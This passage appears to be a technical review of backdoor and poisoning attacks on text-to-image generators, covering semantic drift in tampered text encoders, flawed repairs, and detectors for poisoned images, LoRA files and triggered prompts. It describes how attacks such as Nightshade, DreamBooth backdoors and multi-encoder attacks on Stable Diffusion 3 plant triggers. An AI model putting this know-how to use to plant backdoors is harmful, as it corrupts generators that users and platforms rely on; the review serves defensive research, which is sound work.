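Naseh and colleagues compared LLaVA's judgments with people's for skin tone and for Einstein's hat, but not for gender or age. The rise to 68.5% therefore hasn't been checked by people, although it seems very unlikely that LLaVA's errors were large enough to explain it.

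For skin tone, LLaVA's labels matched the human labels on 97.6% of 500 images. People labeled 445 images as showing a dark-skinned person and LLaVA labeled 437. With 12 disagreements, LLaVA must have missed ten such images and wrongly labeled two. Only 55 images had no dark-skinned person, so the false positive rate of about 4% comes from a very small sample. A false positive rate of this size hardly matters for a rate of 80.8%, but on the unrelated prompts, where the clean model's rate was 7.3%, it could account for nearly half of the positive labels.

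Labelling errors distort the comparison most when the labeller makes more mistakes on one model's images than on the other's. When Yin and colleagues simulated this, an error rate five percentage points higher for one model created a false shift of 0.031, and ten points created one of 0.064. The first is almost as large as the skin-tone shift they measured for LCM. Their checks with human labellers, who could answer "unclear", covered object colours and backgrounds, but not gender or skin tone. They caution that the demographic results describe how a model changed relative to its original and don't establish a broad increase in social bias.

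Published baselines can't replace measuring the clean model. Vice and colleagues collected estimates of how often Stable Diffusion draws men, which ranged from 28% to 71%. The lowest came from a study with only 50 images, and the others differed in model version, prompts and labelling. A tester who compared an attacked model with the wrong estimate could find a large shift where there was none.

Vice and colleagues chose not to label skin tone. They cite a warning from the developers of FACET, a dataset for testing fairness, that labeling it is complex and could do more harm than good. Leaving it out avoids unreliable labels, but their study therefore can't show whether the brand backdoors changed the skin tone of the people in the images.

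## What changes inside the model

The side effects described so far appear in generated images, and finding them can take thousands of images. If an attack altered the text encoder, a tester with a clean copy can compare the embeddings that the two encoders produce for the same prompt, without generating images. Chen and Zhu did this in February 2026, mainly for the *Rickrolling the Artist* attack on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They found that the attack had moved the embeddings of prompts that contained no trigger, and that the embeddings of prompts related to the target had moved furthest.

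### Measuring semantic drift

Chen and Zhu call this movement semantic drift. For a prompt x, the drift vector is

Δf(x) = f_bd(x) − f_clean(x)

where f_clean(x) and f_bd(x) are the embeddings from the clean and the backdoored encoder. The drift score turns the comparison into one number:

SDS(x) = 1 − cos(f_clean(x), f_bd(x))

The score is 0 if both embeddings point in the same direction and rises with the angle between them, regardless of their lengths. The comparison makes sense because the attacker started from the clean encoder, so both versions still use the same coordinates. Two encoders trained separately could represent the same meaning with quite different numbers.

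A high score means an embedding has moved, but the picture may still look right. Chen and Zhu therefore also generated images with both models and compared the images' CLIP similarity.

### Why prompts near the target move most

The attack moves the embeddings of triggered prompts toward the target's embedding while keeping those of clean captions in place. Chen and Zhu argue that the target's embedding moves little because the triggered prompts are moved toward it, but that the space around it has to deform as they converge.

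They describe this with a first-order approximation. For a prompt a small step δ away from the target x₀,

Δf(x₀ + δ) ≈ Δf(x₀) + J δ

The first term is the target's own drift. J is the Jacobian of the drift, a matrix of slopes that gives the change in drift for a step in each direction. If J is large in some direction, a small difference in meaning leads to a large difference in drift.

In a two-dimensional example with invented numbers, the clean embeddings serve as coordinates, the target is at (1, 0), and the attack moves it by (0, 0.05). J adds 1.5 units of upward drift for each unit of distance above the target and none for distance to its right.

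| Prompt | Clean embedding | Drift | Attacked embedding | Drift score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a black and white photo of a cat" (target) | (1, 0) | (0, 0.05) | (1, 0.05) | 0.001 |
| "a grayscale photo of a cat" | (1, 0.2) | (0, 0.35) | (1, 0.55) | 0.046 |
| "a black and white photo of a kitten" | (1.2, 0) | (0, 0.05) | (1.2, 0.05) | 0.001 |

Both neighbours start 0.2 from the target, but the grayscale prompt drifts seven times as far as the kitten prompt, so direction can matter as much as distance.

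The formula is valid only close to the target. It would give distant prompts the largest drift, but the training holds them roughly in place. The formula also doesn't explain what happens to the pictures. The trigger in Chen and Zhu's main example is supposed to produce black-and-white photos, yet the attack makes ordinary requests for black-and-white photos come out in colour. Deforming the space is likely to cause some damage, but it's not obvious that it would cause this kind.

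To test the account, the researchers took a prompt x₀ and M close variants of it, and calculated how fast the drift changes from one to the next:

g(x₀) = (1/M) Σᵢ ‖Δf(xᵢ) − Δf(x₀)‖ / ‖f_clean(xᵢ) − f_clean(x₀)‖

In the example above, the ratio is 1.5 for the grayscale prompt and 0 for the kitten, so g is 0.75. The researchers also calculated the share of the variation in drift that lies along its two strongest directions. A real embedding has hundreds of dimensions, so a high share means that neighbouring prompts move together. Both measures were higher around prompts for the target style than around controls. The researchers present these results in graphs without giving the numbers, so the size of the difference is hard to judge.

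An image encoder backdoored with an attack called Noisy Alignment showed a similar pattern. The target was the lorikeet, a kind of parrot. Pictures of other birds drifted slightly more than pictures of lorikeets, as expected if the target is nearly fixed. Unrelated pictures drifted least, but the researchers had first aligned the two encoders on unrelated pictures, which by itself would make their drift look small.

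### Results for prompts without a trigger

None of the prompts in the main experiment contained the trigger. For the black-and-white target, Chen and Zhu used the 120 related prompts and 120 controls described earlier, and built the blur prompts the same way. For the dog target, they combined 20 kinds of dog, such as "a puppy" and "a husky", with six neutral terms such as "photo".

| Target of the backdoor | Mean drift, related prompts vs controls | Test of the change in CLIP similarity |
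|---|---|---|
| Black and white | 9.43 times | t = −3.61, p < 0.001 |
| Blur | 3.17 times | not reported |
| Dog | 1.50 times | t = 0.21, p = 0.83 |

The ratios do not show how large the drift was. The controls barely moved, so even a modest drift can be nine times theirs. The means also do not show the wide spread among the related prompts, a few of which moved much further than the rest.

For the pictures, the researchers took each prompt's CLIP similarity under the attacked model minus its similarity under the clean model. They compared the average change in the two groups with Welch's t-test:

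t = (mean_related − mean_control) / √(s²_related/n_related + s²_control/n_control)

Here s² is the variance within a group and n is the number of prompts. With 120 prompts in each group, a t of −3.61 means the group averages differ by a little under half a standard deviation. So the black-and-white backdoor did clear damage on average, but many of the prompts probably still worked. The worst losses were about 0.10, a third of the usual score. In the sample pictures, requests for a woman reading a book in a black-and-white style produced colour images and cartoons.

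The p-value is probably somewhat too small, because the test treats all 120 prompts as independent even though some are nearly the same request, such as "grayscale photo of a cat" and "monochrome photo of a cat".

### Hidden damage from the dog backdoor

The dog backdoor caused no measurable average loss. Chen and Zhu nevertheless argue that it does "severe, targeted" damage to the most vulnerable prompts. Their evidence is the size of the loss at the bad end of each group:

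| Portion of prompts that lost at least this much | Controls | Dog prompts | Extra loss for dog prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0126 | 0.0185 | 0.0059 |
| 5% | 0.0229 | 0.0261 | 0.0032 |
| 1% | 0.0423 | 0.0415 | −0.0008 |

These figures don't support the claim. At the 1% level, the controls did slightly worse than the dog prompts. In a group of 120, that level depends on one or two prompts, and the 5% level on about six. The widest gap, 0.0059 at the 10% level, is small compared with the 0.10 losses for black and white, and the researchers don't estimate how much these values would vary by chance. Since prompts unrelated to dogs had similar losses, much of the variation could come from slightly different embeddings leading to different compositions.

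CLIP similarity could also be the wrong test. If the drift moved "a husky" toward "a dog", the model would still draw a dog, perhaps of another breed, and the score might hardly change. Counting how often each breed appears would be a better test for this damage.

### Whether styles are more fragile than objects

Chen and Zhu think style backdoors spread further because a style applies to any subject. An encoder may represent "black and white" as one direction shared by prompts about cats, cities and cakes, so an attack that disturbs this direction would shift the representations of all those prompts. Prompts about dogs may occupy a more compact region. In the researchers' layer-by-layer analysis, a few directions accounted for most of the drift throughout the encoder for the black-and-white attack, while the drift for the dog attack was spread over more directions.

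This explanation is plausible, but it is based on two styles and one object. The same paper's Nightshade experiment also complicates it. That experiment used 100 mismatched pet pictures to make requests for dogs produce cats, then tested prompts about cats. The images from these prompts drifted more than the controls and lost CLIP similarity, even though a cat is an object. The experiment trained the generator on images, not just the encoder on text, so the difference could come from the training method. Planting many styles and objects with the same method would distinguish between the two explanations.

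### How the entry point affects precision

An attack that only adds a token to the encoder's dictionary should cause no drift on other prompts. Chen and Zhu tested this method with a black-and-white target, and the changes in CLIP similarity centred on zero for both related prompts and controls. The rare drops are odd because the rest of the encoder was frozen. A prompt without the new token has exactly the same embedding as before, so the same starting noise should produce the same picture. The drops presumably came from something in the test procedure, which is another reason not to read much into a few bad scores in the dog test.

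In 2023, Huang and colleagues compared new tokens with DreamBooth, which retrains the denoiser, on an early Stable Diffusion model. They made ten backdoored models with each method and asked for seven ordinary objects without the trigger. With new tokens, the average share of correct pictures was 99% or 100% for every object, about the same as for the clean model. With DreamBooth, it ranged from 6% for fridges to 43% for dogs. In one of these models, where "[V] fridge" was meant to produce a dog, 100 requests each for backpacks, bowls, cans and fridges produced no correct pictures.

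| Entry point | Evidence on prompts without the trigger |
|---|---|
| New token in the dictionary | No average loss near a style target; ordinary objects unaffected |
| Retrained text encoder | Significant loss near a style target; none detected near a dog target |
| Retrained denoiser (DreamBooth) | Most requests for ordinary objects failed |

The DreamBooth result is extreme and may reflect the training data more than the denoiser. Huang and colleagues trained on only four to six pictures, with nothing to preserve the model's other concepts. The experiment in which a hateful meme spread from cats to trucks used a similar setup. The Hydra attack also retrains the denoiser but includes harmless examples, and most ordinary requests still worked even with 500 backdoors.

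Chen and Zhu did not test attacks on the denoiser, and their drift score can't detect them. If the attacker doesn't change the text encoder, every embedding stays the same and the score is 0 for every prompt, however much the pictures change. A tester would have to compare the pictures or the noise that the original and altered denoisers predict.

The best substitute is research on concept erasure, which edits a generator so that it can no longer draw something unwanted. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested six such methods, most of which edit the denoiser. They generated four images for each of 5,056 prompts, which combined objects with sizes, colours and materials. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the share of correct pictures for concepts that should have survived fell from about 92% to between 53% and 67%, depending on the method.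 The damage was greatest for concepts close to the erased one. For example, erasing "red car" also damaged "red bus".

These rates make it unlikely that damage to neighbouring concepts is limited to text encoders. They are not estimates for backdoors, because erasure is meant to destroy a concept, while a backdoor is meant to leave ordinary requests unaffected.

Wang and colleagues, who developed Hydra, suggest that such interference could arise in the denoiser when several backdoors use the same cross-attention layers, because the image regions influenced by different words start to overlap. Their sample maps for earlier attacks show attention spreading out as the number of backdoors grows. Saha and colleagues also saw attention scattered over irrelevant regions when the erased object still appeared. Neither result shows that scattered attention caused the damage.

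### Generators with several text encoders

Stable Diffusion 1.4 has a single text encoder, while Stable Diffusion 3 combines the output of three. Two are CLIP models, CLIP-L and the larger CLIP-G, and the third is T5-XXL, a language model. Chen, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Just Enough*, backdoored each encoder separately with the training method from *Rickrolling the Artist* and then generated images with every combination of clean and tampered encoders. The number an attacker needs depends on the target:

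| What the trigger changes | Encoders needed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| An object, such as a dog | CLIP-G | 100% |
| The style | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | about 100% |
| An action, such as pointing | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 76% |
| The whole picture | all three | 98% |

Tampering with T5-XXL as well did not help with actions, and tampering with only the two CLIP encoders replaced the whole picture 70% of the time. This difference between the encoders may be specific to Stable Diffusion 3. On FLUX, which has two encoders, an earlier attack called TWIST turned dogs into cats by altering only T5-XXL.

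The study then introduces MELT, which leaves the encoders' original weights in place and trains small LoRA add-ons for only the encoders it needs. MELT matched the success of full retraining while training at most 0.2% as many parameters. Training a few parameters can therefore have a large effect on triggered prompts, but the study doesn't show whether it also causes less drift on other prompts.

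A clean encoder may not limit the side effects, even though it still passes a correct description to the denoiser. In the results for styles, two tampered CLIP encoders overrode a clean T5-XXL almost every time, so drift in the CLIP encoders could presumably reach the picture as well.

Chen and colleagues tested for side effects only with general captions. FID was 24.46 for the clean model and between 24.3 and 26.0 for the attacked ones, with the highest values when the trigger replaced the whole picture. One of their style targets was black and white, but they report no results for ordinary requests for black-and-white photos, which the earlier encoder attack had damaged. Their CLIP scores add little because the measurement may have been faulty or on a different scale. The clean model scored only 15.03 on its own prompts, while a clean Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 26.44 in the study of semantic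 backdoors.

### Whether disabling the trigger repairs the drift

Many defences try to make a known trigger harmless. Zhongqi Wang and colleagues (2024), in *T2IShield*, locate the suspicious token t and edit the model so that it has the same effect as an empty prompt:

φ(t) ≈ φ(∅)

where φ is the model's representation of a text. Chen and Zhu argue that this leaves the drift in place. If the edit mainly changes t, then a prompt x without t should still have almost the same embedding as in the backdoored model:

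f_mit(x) ≈ f_bd(x)

where f_mit is the encoder after the edit. The attack success rate could fall to zero while "a black and white photo of a cat" still came out in colour.

Chen and Zhu infer this conclusion but don't measure it. Their argument is weakest where it assumes that the edit affects only prompts containing the trigger. The experiments on concept erasure suggest that edits often affect other prompts, which could undo some of the drift or make it worse.

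*T2IShield* tested repaired versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 only on prompts that contained a trigger, so its experiments don't settle the question. ReFACT, which edits the text encoder, cut the attack success rate from 97% to 1% and raised the pictures' similarity to those for harmless prompts from 0.52 to 0.85. UCE, which edits the cross-attention layers, cut the success rate to 20%, but the similarity rose only to 0.53 because the pictures were often corrupted.

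*Backdoor Sentinel* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct measurement. The researchers repaired four backdoored versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and compared the pictures these versions made from clean prompts with a clean model's. The table gives the FID between the two sets of pictures, with the attack success rate in brackets. TNC-Detox is the researchers' own method.

| Backdoor | Before repair | ReFACT | UCE | TNC-Detox |
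|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, single-token trigger | 39.3 (100%) | 39.4 (0.5%) | 128.5 (0.8%) | 43.5 (0%) |
| BadT2I, longer trigger | 41.2 (100%) | 41.2 (74.5%) | 46.7 (0.1%) | 46.6 (0%) |
| EvilEdit | 36.3 (46.8%) | 36.8 (37.3%) | 112.4 (0.6%) | 44.4 (4%) |
| DreamBooth | 54.8 (92.9%) | 54.8 (81.7%) | 73.3 (91.4%) | 35.1 (2%) |

In the first row, ReFACT disabled the trigger almost completely and left the FID unchanged. This fits Chen and Zhu's argument, but it doesn't test semantic drift. All four backdoors are in the denoiser, which ReFACT doesn't alter, and the clean prompts were general captions, not requests close to the target.

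An FID of 39.3 is also hard to interpret without knowing the FID between two batches from the same clean model. The repaired DreamBooth model scored 35.1 against that clean model, so chance differences probably account for no more than about 35 points. On that estimate, roughly 20 points of its original 54.8 were real damage, which TNC-Detox repaired.

TNC-Detox can do this because it trains the damaged model toward pictures that a second, reference model generates from the prompts that set off the backdoor. For the other three backdoors, however, the repair raised the FID by four to eight points, so removing the trigger made images from ordinary prompts somewhat worse. The average FID over all four attacks barely changed, from 42.9 before the repair to 42.4 after, because the improvement on one backdoor offset the losses on the other three. The test also favoured TNC-Detox, because the reference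 was the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, the clean version of the model under repair.

A repair made without a reference can preserve the side effects. *Sealing The Backdoor* (Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and colleagues, 2025) trains a backdoored model to respond to a triggered prompt as it does to the same prompt without the trigger. This removed a patch backdoor from all 100 test images and a black-and-white backdoor from 93. But the method assumes that the model's pictures for clean prompts are still right. If the model already draws a colour picture when a user asks for black and white, the training will preserve that error. The researchers measured side effects with a visual quality score on 100 random prompts, few of which are likely to have asked for black-and-white photos.

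Chen and Zhu recommend training the damaged encoder to match a clean one on a wide range of prompts, while keeping prompts with similar meanings close together. The attack they studied most changes only the text encoder, so if a clean copy is available, it is easier to restore that copy, which removes both the trigger and the drift. Their argument about trigger removal would be easy to test by repairing a backdoored encoder with ReFACT and measuring the drift again on the same 240 prompts.

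## Detecting poisoned training data and tampered models before use

Repairing a tampered model can leave side effects, so it is better to catch poisoned images before training and tampered models before use. Detection has improved greatly for two kinds of attack. A 2025 detector recognises almost all images altered with Nightshade, and a 2026 scanner finds most of the tested backdoors in LoRA files within seconds. Subtly biased models and poisoned images with truthful captions are still hard to detect.

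### Filters tested against Nightshade

In 2023, Shan and colleagues tested several defences against their own attack, using SDXL and a smaller generator trained from scratch. They made 300 poisoned images for each concept they attacked.

One filter removes the images with the highest training loss on a clean model, because the noise should be harder to predict when an image contradicts its caption. Another removes images with low CLIP similarity to their captions. A third computes each image's gradient, which describes how training on that image would change the model's weights, and uses an outlier detector to flag images with unusual gradients.

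The table shows how these filters did at a false alarm rate of 10%.

| Filter | Nightshade images caught | Drop in attack success after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 47% | under 5% |
| Image-text match | 47% | under 4% |
| Gradient outliers | under 32% | not reported |

The loss filter did poorly because web collections contain many odd pictures and bad captions, which also have high losses. The match filter caught 89% of crudely mislabelled images, but CLIP still matches a Nightshade picture of a dog with a dog caption. Shan and colleagues suggest that a matching model customised for this purpose might do better.

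A company could also watch for a sudden rise in the number of images about one concept, but these numbers vary a lot even without an attack. The researchers drew two random samples of 500,000 images from LAION-5B, a collection of billions of web images, and repeated this ten times. On average, the frequency of more than 19% of concepts differed by over 30% between the two samples. Adding the poisoned images changed the frequency of over 91% of the attacked concepts by less than 30%, so most attacks would look like normal variation.

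The last defence replaces every caption with one written by a captioning model. With Nightshade images, the new captions often named the poisoned concept again, and attack success fell by less than 6%. The defence should work against crude poison, since a captioning model would normally describe a cat as a cat.

Machine-written captions have since become common in training data, which gives attackers another target. *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) examines altered images that make a captioning model write a false description. The attack succeeded more than 73% of the time against commercial services from Google and Microsoft. Some defences worked, but attackers could adapt to get around them.

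### What a 10% false alarm rate costs

Suppose a company collects 100,000 good images and an attacker adds 300 Nightshade images. At a false alarm rate of 10%, the match filter discards about 10,000 good images and 141 poisoned ones. The remaining 159 poisoned images are still enough for the attack. Checking the discarded images by hand would mean looking at about 70 good images for each poisoned one.

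Shan and colleagues report that 63% of the flagged images were poisoned. At these detection and false alarm rates, the test set must have had about one poisoned image for every three clean ones, far more than a company would expect in practice.

Against crude poison, the same filter would leave only 33 of the 300 poisoned images, far fewer than the roughly 750 that the crude attack needed on SDXL. It would still discard a tenth of the company's good data. Unusual images are the most likely to be lost, and a generator needs them to learn rare subjects.

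### Detecting the alterations themselves

*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) instead trained a detector to recognise the alterations that Nightshade makes. In testing, it caught 99.98% of Nightshade images and raised no false alarms. The test was limited, so the detector could still have a low false alarm rate, but it should wrongly discard far fewer than 10,000 of 100,000 clean images.

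The detector takes advantage of the fact that anyone can download Nightshade. The researchers used the public tool to make as many poisoned examples as they needed. Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, describe how the detector then works. A neural network called an autoencoder filters out the content of the picture and produces an estimate of the alteration, δ̂. The detector measures the entropy of this estimate:

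H(δ̂) = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of pixels in δ̂ that have the value k. If δ̂ is blank, all pixels have the same value and the entropy is 0. The detector flags the image if the entropy is above a threshold, and subtracts δ̂ from the image to get a clean copy.

Martin and colleagues also studied why alterations made by Nightshade and Glaze, a related tool that disguises an artist's style, are easy to recognise. Both tools add patterns that follow the content of the picture and are much more regular than random noise. Using several such tools on the same image made the pattern easier to detect.

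Shan and colleagues argued that Nightshade helps artists even when it is detected, because a detected image works as a "do-not-train" sign and a company would leave it out of its training data. LightShed weakens this argument because it also cleans the image, so a company could then train on it. A special tool may not even be needed. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, removed six kinds of protective alteration, including watermarks, with ordinary image-editing models.

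LightShed can't detect poisoning when the attacker hasn't altered the pixels in this way. An image of a cat captioned "dog" has no hidden pattern, and neither does an image of a president whose caption omits the red tie. About 78% of the image-caption pairs that Naseh and colleagues generated also passed the threshold LAION-400M used to check that captions match their images.

### Poisoned examples that look correct

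Finding this kind of poison requires comparing examples across the whole collection. *TraceGuard* (2026) ranks image-text pairs by several features and removes those that consistently rank as suspicious. It also sets the number to remove without being given the number of poisoned pairs. In principle, such a method could detect a logo that recurs in many otherwise normal pictures, but this would need to be tested on data such as the Silent Branding datasets.

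Attackers can also poison the preference data that developers use to refine a generator after its main training. Each example has two pictures and a label for the better one. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) tested attacks on SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5. When the poisoned pairs were labelled again, the new label matched the attacker's intended choice for 91.67% of them, so checking the labels would miss most of the poisoned pairs.

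A filter based on how unusual the preferred image was did better overall. It rated a poisoned example as more suspicious than a clean one 80.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But when set to flag only 1% of clean examples, it caught just 6.4% of the poisoned ones, so it would be of little use to a company that can't discard much data.

### Scanning LoRA files for triggers

People who download a finished model usually don't have its training data, so they have to check the model without it. LoRA files are easier to check than whole models because they contain only the changes to the weights. *TokenScanner*, published in September 2026, searches these changes for signs of a trigger.

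The idea is that training leaves a trace of very frequent words. Each time a trigger appears in a training caption, it changes the weights in a way that depends on the trigger's embedding. These changes add up over hundreds of captions, so the trigger should later produce a much stronger response than an unrelated word.

The scanner measures this response for every entry in the text encoder's dictionary. For changes to the denoiser, the score of a word w is

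S(w) = median(‖ΔW_K h(w)‖ · ‖ΔW_V h(w)‖)

where ΔW_K and ΔW_V are the file's changes to the matrices that produce keys and values in a cross-attention layer, and h(w) is the word's embedding in a short phrase such as "a photo of ...". The median is taken over all cross-attention layers and four such phrases. If the file changes the text encoder, the scanner also measures how far each word's embedding moves.

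A backdoor should give a few words much higher scores than the rest. The scanner measures this in the denoiser by dividing the sum of the top five scores by the sum of the top 20. The result is 0.25 if all 20 scores are equal, and 50/65, or 0.77, if five words score 10 and the other 15 score 1. The scanner flags a file if its result is higher than those of about 90% of a set of harmless reference files. It generates no images, and a scan on Stable Diffusion 1.5 takes between 0.4 and 3.4 seconds, not counting setup.

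The researchers tested it on 840 backdoored LoRA files (120 for each of seven attack settings) and 840 popular files from public sharing platforms. It caught 96.55% of the backdoored files, with a false alarm rate of 10.95%. The top-ranked word was the trigger or part of it in 89.40% of the backdoored files, and one of the top five words was the trigger or part of it in 99.40%. The detection rate was lowest for the VillanDiffusion attack, at 80%. A stricter threshold cut the false alarm rate to 5.24% but lowered the overall detection rate to 84.29%.

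A platform couldn't ban every flagged file, because many would be harmless. Suppose it scanned 868,069 files, the number that Civitai reportedly trains in a month, and one in a thousand had a backdoor. The scanner would catch about 840 backdoored files and flag about 95,000 harmless ones. The ranking makes these false alarms easier to deal with, because the platform can generate pictures for the top five words and check them for anything unexpected.

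### How an imprecise trigger affects the scan

A backdoor can be easier to find if it also responds to words similar to its trigger. If the trigger is "fashion", "fashionable" may also get a high score, which gives the tester another clue. The scanner therefore adds up the top five scores instead of using only the highest.

But the effect can also spread too far for this measure. In a test on newer generators, one trigger raised the scores of more than 900 related dictionary entries, so the top five no longer stood out from the top 20 and detection got worse. Comparing a much larger group of words brought the detection rate back to 100%. A tester who doesn't know how precise the backdoor is may therefore need to try several group sizes.

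The scan also tests one dictionary entry at a time. The seven settings used keywords, adjectives, added text and look-alike characters, so the results don't show whether the scan would find a backdoor that responds to a sentence form or to a whole scene described in any wording.

### Why other detectors do less well

Several older detectors, including Elijah, TERD and Diff-Cleanse, were built for a different kind of backdoor, in which the trigger is a pattern added to the random noise from which the picture starts. The detector reconstructs the pattern by looking for a change to the noise that makes the model's output shift. Noise consists of continuous numbers, so the detector can adjust its guess in small steps and check whether each step brings it closer.

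A text trigger leaves the starting noise normal, so inspecting the noise can't reveal it. Words also can't be adjusted gradually, as noise can, because there is no word halfway between "latte" and "coffee". The CLIP dictionary has nearly 50,000 entries, which can form about 1.2 billion pairs, so testing every two-word trigger by generating pictures is infeasible.

PEFTGuard, a detector that learns from examples of harmless and poisoned add-on files, does apply to text triggers. Chen and colleagues, who developed the poisoned LoRA attack, trained it on 200 files of each kind. It correctly classified 84% of new files with a familiar target and 78% of files with an unfamiliar one. It caught every poisoned file, so all its mistakes were false alarms. Because harmless files made up half of the test, the false alarm rates were 32% and 44%.

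TokenScanner detected at least 95.83% of files from the same attack, with a much lower false alarm rate and without learning from poisoned examples. But the two tests used different files, so the comparison is approximate.

### Searching for unknown biases

A tester may not know what an attacker changed, especially if the pictures still match their prompts. Cai, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDebias*, used a vision-language model to look for features that kept appearing although the prompt hadn't asked for them. The method scores each feature a for a concept c:

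Severity(c, a) = (images with a) / (all images for c) − expected share of a

It reports a feature if the score is above 0.6 and at least three images show it. For example, if eight of ten presidents are bald and the tester expects one in ten to be, the score is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7.

Cai and colleagues tested AutoDebias on 17 backdoored versions of Stable Diffusion 2. It was right 91.6% of the time with ten images and 68.1% with three. They report 31.1% for OpenBias, an earlier tool for finding biases that nobody has specified in advance. That average covers only two of the five categories of bias, because OpenBias wasn't designed for details such as spiky hair. AutoDebias scored 98.7% and 96.2% in those two categories.

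The test was easier than a real search because it started from prompts that might activate the backdoor and used images that people had selected for showing the intended bias. The results therefore show that the method can usually identify a strange feature in images that contain it, but not how often it would find an unknown trigger or wrongly flag a clean model.

The 0.6 threshold could also miss weaker backdoors. The test models showed their biases in about 90% of images, but the six word-pair backdoors by Naseh and colleagues were weaker on varied prompts. If the expected share is the clean model's rate, only the doctor backdoor would pass the threshold, with a score of 0.63. The professor backdoor would just miss it at 0.599. The professor backdoor was much stronger on a single simple prompt, so detection could depend on which prompts the tester uses.

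Vision-language models may also classify the same images differently. Cai and colleagues compared several ways to remove a backdoor and used three such models to evaluate the results. After one attempt to remove a racial bias, two of the models still detected it in at least 95% of images, while the third detected it in only 1.7%.

Naseh and colleagues' clustering test, described earlier, starts with the two trigger words rather than searching for them, so at best it can confirm a suspicion about two particular words. The researchers compared 100 prompts containing both words with 100 containing only the noun. For the Einstein backdoor, the figures for the two clusters were 16.9% and 53.8% in the attacked model and 39.2% and 37.9% in the clean one. The researchers present these as the distribution of triggered prompts, but neither pair adds up to 100%, so it isn't clear what the percentages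 mean.

### Using side effects as evidence

Side effects could make an unknown backdoor much easier to find. With the professor backdoor, for example, "professor" alone produced women about 60% of the time, compared with 15% for the clean model. A tester with a clean copy would notice the change without guessing that the trigger also included "cinematic".

With 20 images from each model, the tester would expect three images of women from the clean copy and 12 from the attacked one. A gap that large would arise by chance for at most a few words in a thousand, and the tester could check those again with more images. Testing 1,000 common words this way takes 40,000 images, compared with about 3 billion for the exhaustive test of word pairs described earlier.

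More precise backdoors leave less evidence. "Doctor" alone raised the share of dark-skinned people from 16.6% to 33.9%. A tester would need about 95 independent images from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. "Writing" alone raised the rate of images showing the bald president in a red tie only from 0.3% to 1.0%, an increase that a general search would almost certainly miss.

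Side effects near the target can also be evidence of tampering. Wu and colleagues, whose hateful meme spread from cats to trucks, found that such side effects make an attack less stealthy. For example, a tester could ask for ordinary black-and-white photos and check whether the suspect model does worse than the clean copy. If the text encoder has changed, the drift score used by Chen and Zhu can help choose which prompts to try. But a normal result doesn't prove the model is clean, since Chen and Zhu's dog backdoor caused no measurable average loss around its target.

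Differences don't prove an attack either, because harmless changes such as speeding up a model can also alter who appears in its pictures. If the suspect file is supposed to be an exact copy of a published model, the tester can simply compare the two files instead, and any difference means that someone has changed the weights.

### When there is no clean copy

A user can check a LoRA file by setting its strength to zero, regenerating the same pictures with the base model alone, and comparing the results. This only tests the LoRA file, so the base model still has to be trustworthy. A full model adapted from a published one can be compared with the original in the same way, if the tester knows which version it came from.

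A model trained from scratch on private data has no clean original to compare it with. Some poisoning is still obvious, such as when a request for a dog produces a cat. Changes to details the prompt doesn't specify are harder to judge. One option is to compare similar words within the same model. If "professor" produced women 60% of the time but "lecturer" and "academic" did so 15% of the time, that would be a reason to investigate, but not proof, since the training pictures for the three words may differ for reasons unrelated to poisoning. The test would also fail if the backdoor had affected all three words.

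Developers can make such checks easier by keeping the training data and earlier model versions, so an auditor can find out when a suspicious behaviour first appeared.

### Cases outside the laboratory

There appears to be no documented case of someone finding a maliciously poisoned image generator in public use. The closest examples are researchers' own tests. Chen and colleagues uploaded poisoned LoRA files to Civitai and LibLib, where the files passed the platforms' checks and worked in their online image services. Chen's team kept the files private and deleted them afterwards. In a separate pilot, harmless-looking variants of popular files got more than 100 downloads within a day, which suggests that an attacker could find victims quickly. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* identified web domains that an attacker could buy, but the researchers replaced the images only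 in their own copy of the data.

Poisoned images are probably common on the web. According to Research in Germany's *Light in the darkness* (2025), people had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade more than 8.8 million times. Download counts don't show how many altered images ended up in training data, or whether they damaged any commercial generator. A company that filtered them out, or discarded a damaged model, would have little reason to announce it.

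The lack of known cases is weak evidence that attacks are rare, because few people could notice one. The platforms in Chen and colleagues' study didn't inspect weights, and users have no reason to report a picture that matches their prompt. In the TokenScanner test, the researchers assumed that all 840 popular public files were harmless, so when the scanner flagged 92 of them, they counted all 92 as false alarms. Testing the top-ranked words in those 92 files would be a good first step in looking for real cases.

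## Detecting a trigger when a prompt is submitted

Someone who runs a downloaded generator can check each submitted prompt and refuse those that seem to contain a trigger. This requires neither the training data nor a scan of the whole vocabulary. The available detectors work very well on some backdoors but barely better than guessing on others. If triggers are rare, most of the detectors' alarms will be false.

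Scanning the prompt text alone isn't enough to detect a trigger, because many triggers look like ordinary text. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) tested four text scanners on backdoors in models that generate an image piece by piece, as a language model generates text. None of the scanners was reliable when tested on 100 clean and 100 triggered prompts for each type of trigger. Swapped characters were sometimes flagged, apparently only because they made the text look slightly garbled.

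Most detectors therefore look for traces of the backdoor in the generator's internal calculations or its pictures. The detection rate is the share of triggered prompts that a detector flags. Many studies report AUROC or accuracy instead. AUROC is the chance that the detector rates a random triggered prompt as more suspicious than a random clean one. Accuracy is the share of all test prompts that it classifies correctly. Guessing scores 50% on AUROC, and on accuracy too if half the prompts have a trigger, as in most of these tests.

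### Unusual cross-attention

Cross-attention gives each word a map of the image regions it influences. For "a dog on a beach", the maps for "dog" and "beach" normally cover different areas. Some triggers make all the maps look alike, and *T2IShield* (2024) uses this similarity to detect them. One version, FTT, measures how much the maps differ, and another, CDA, analyses how they vary together.

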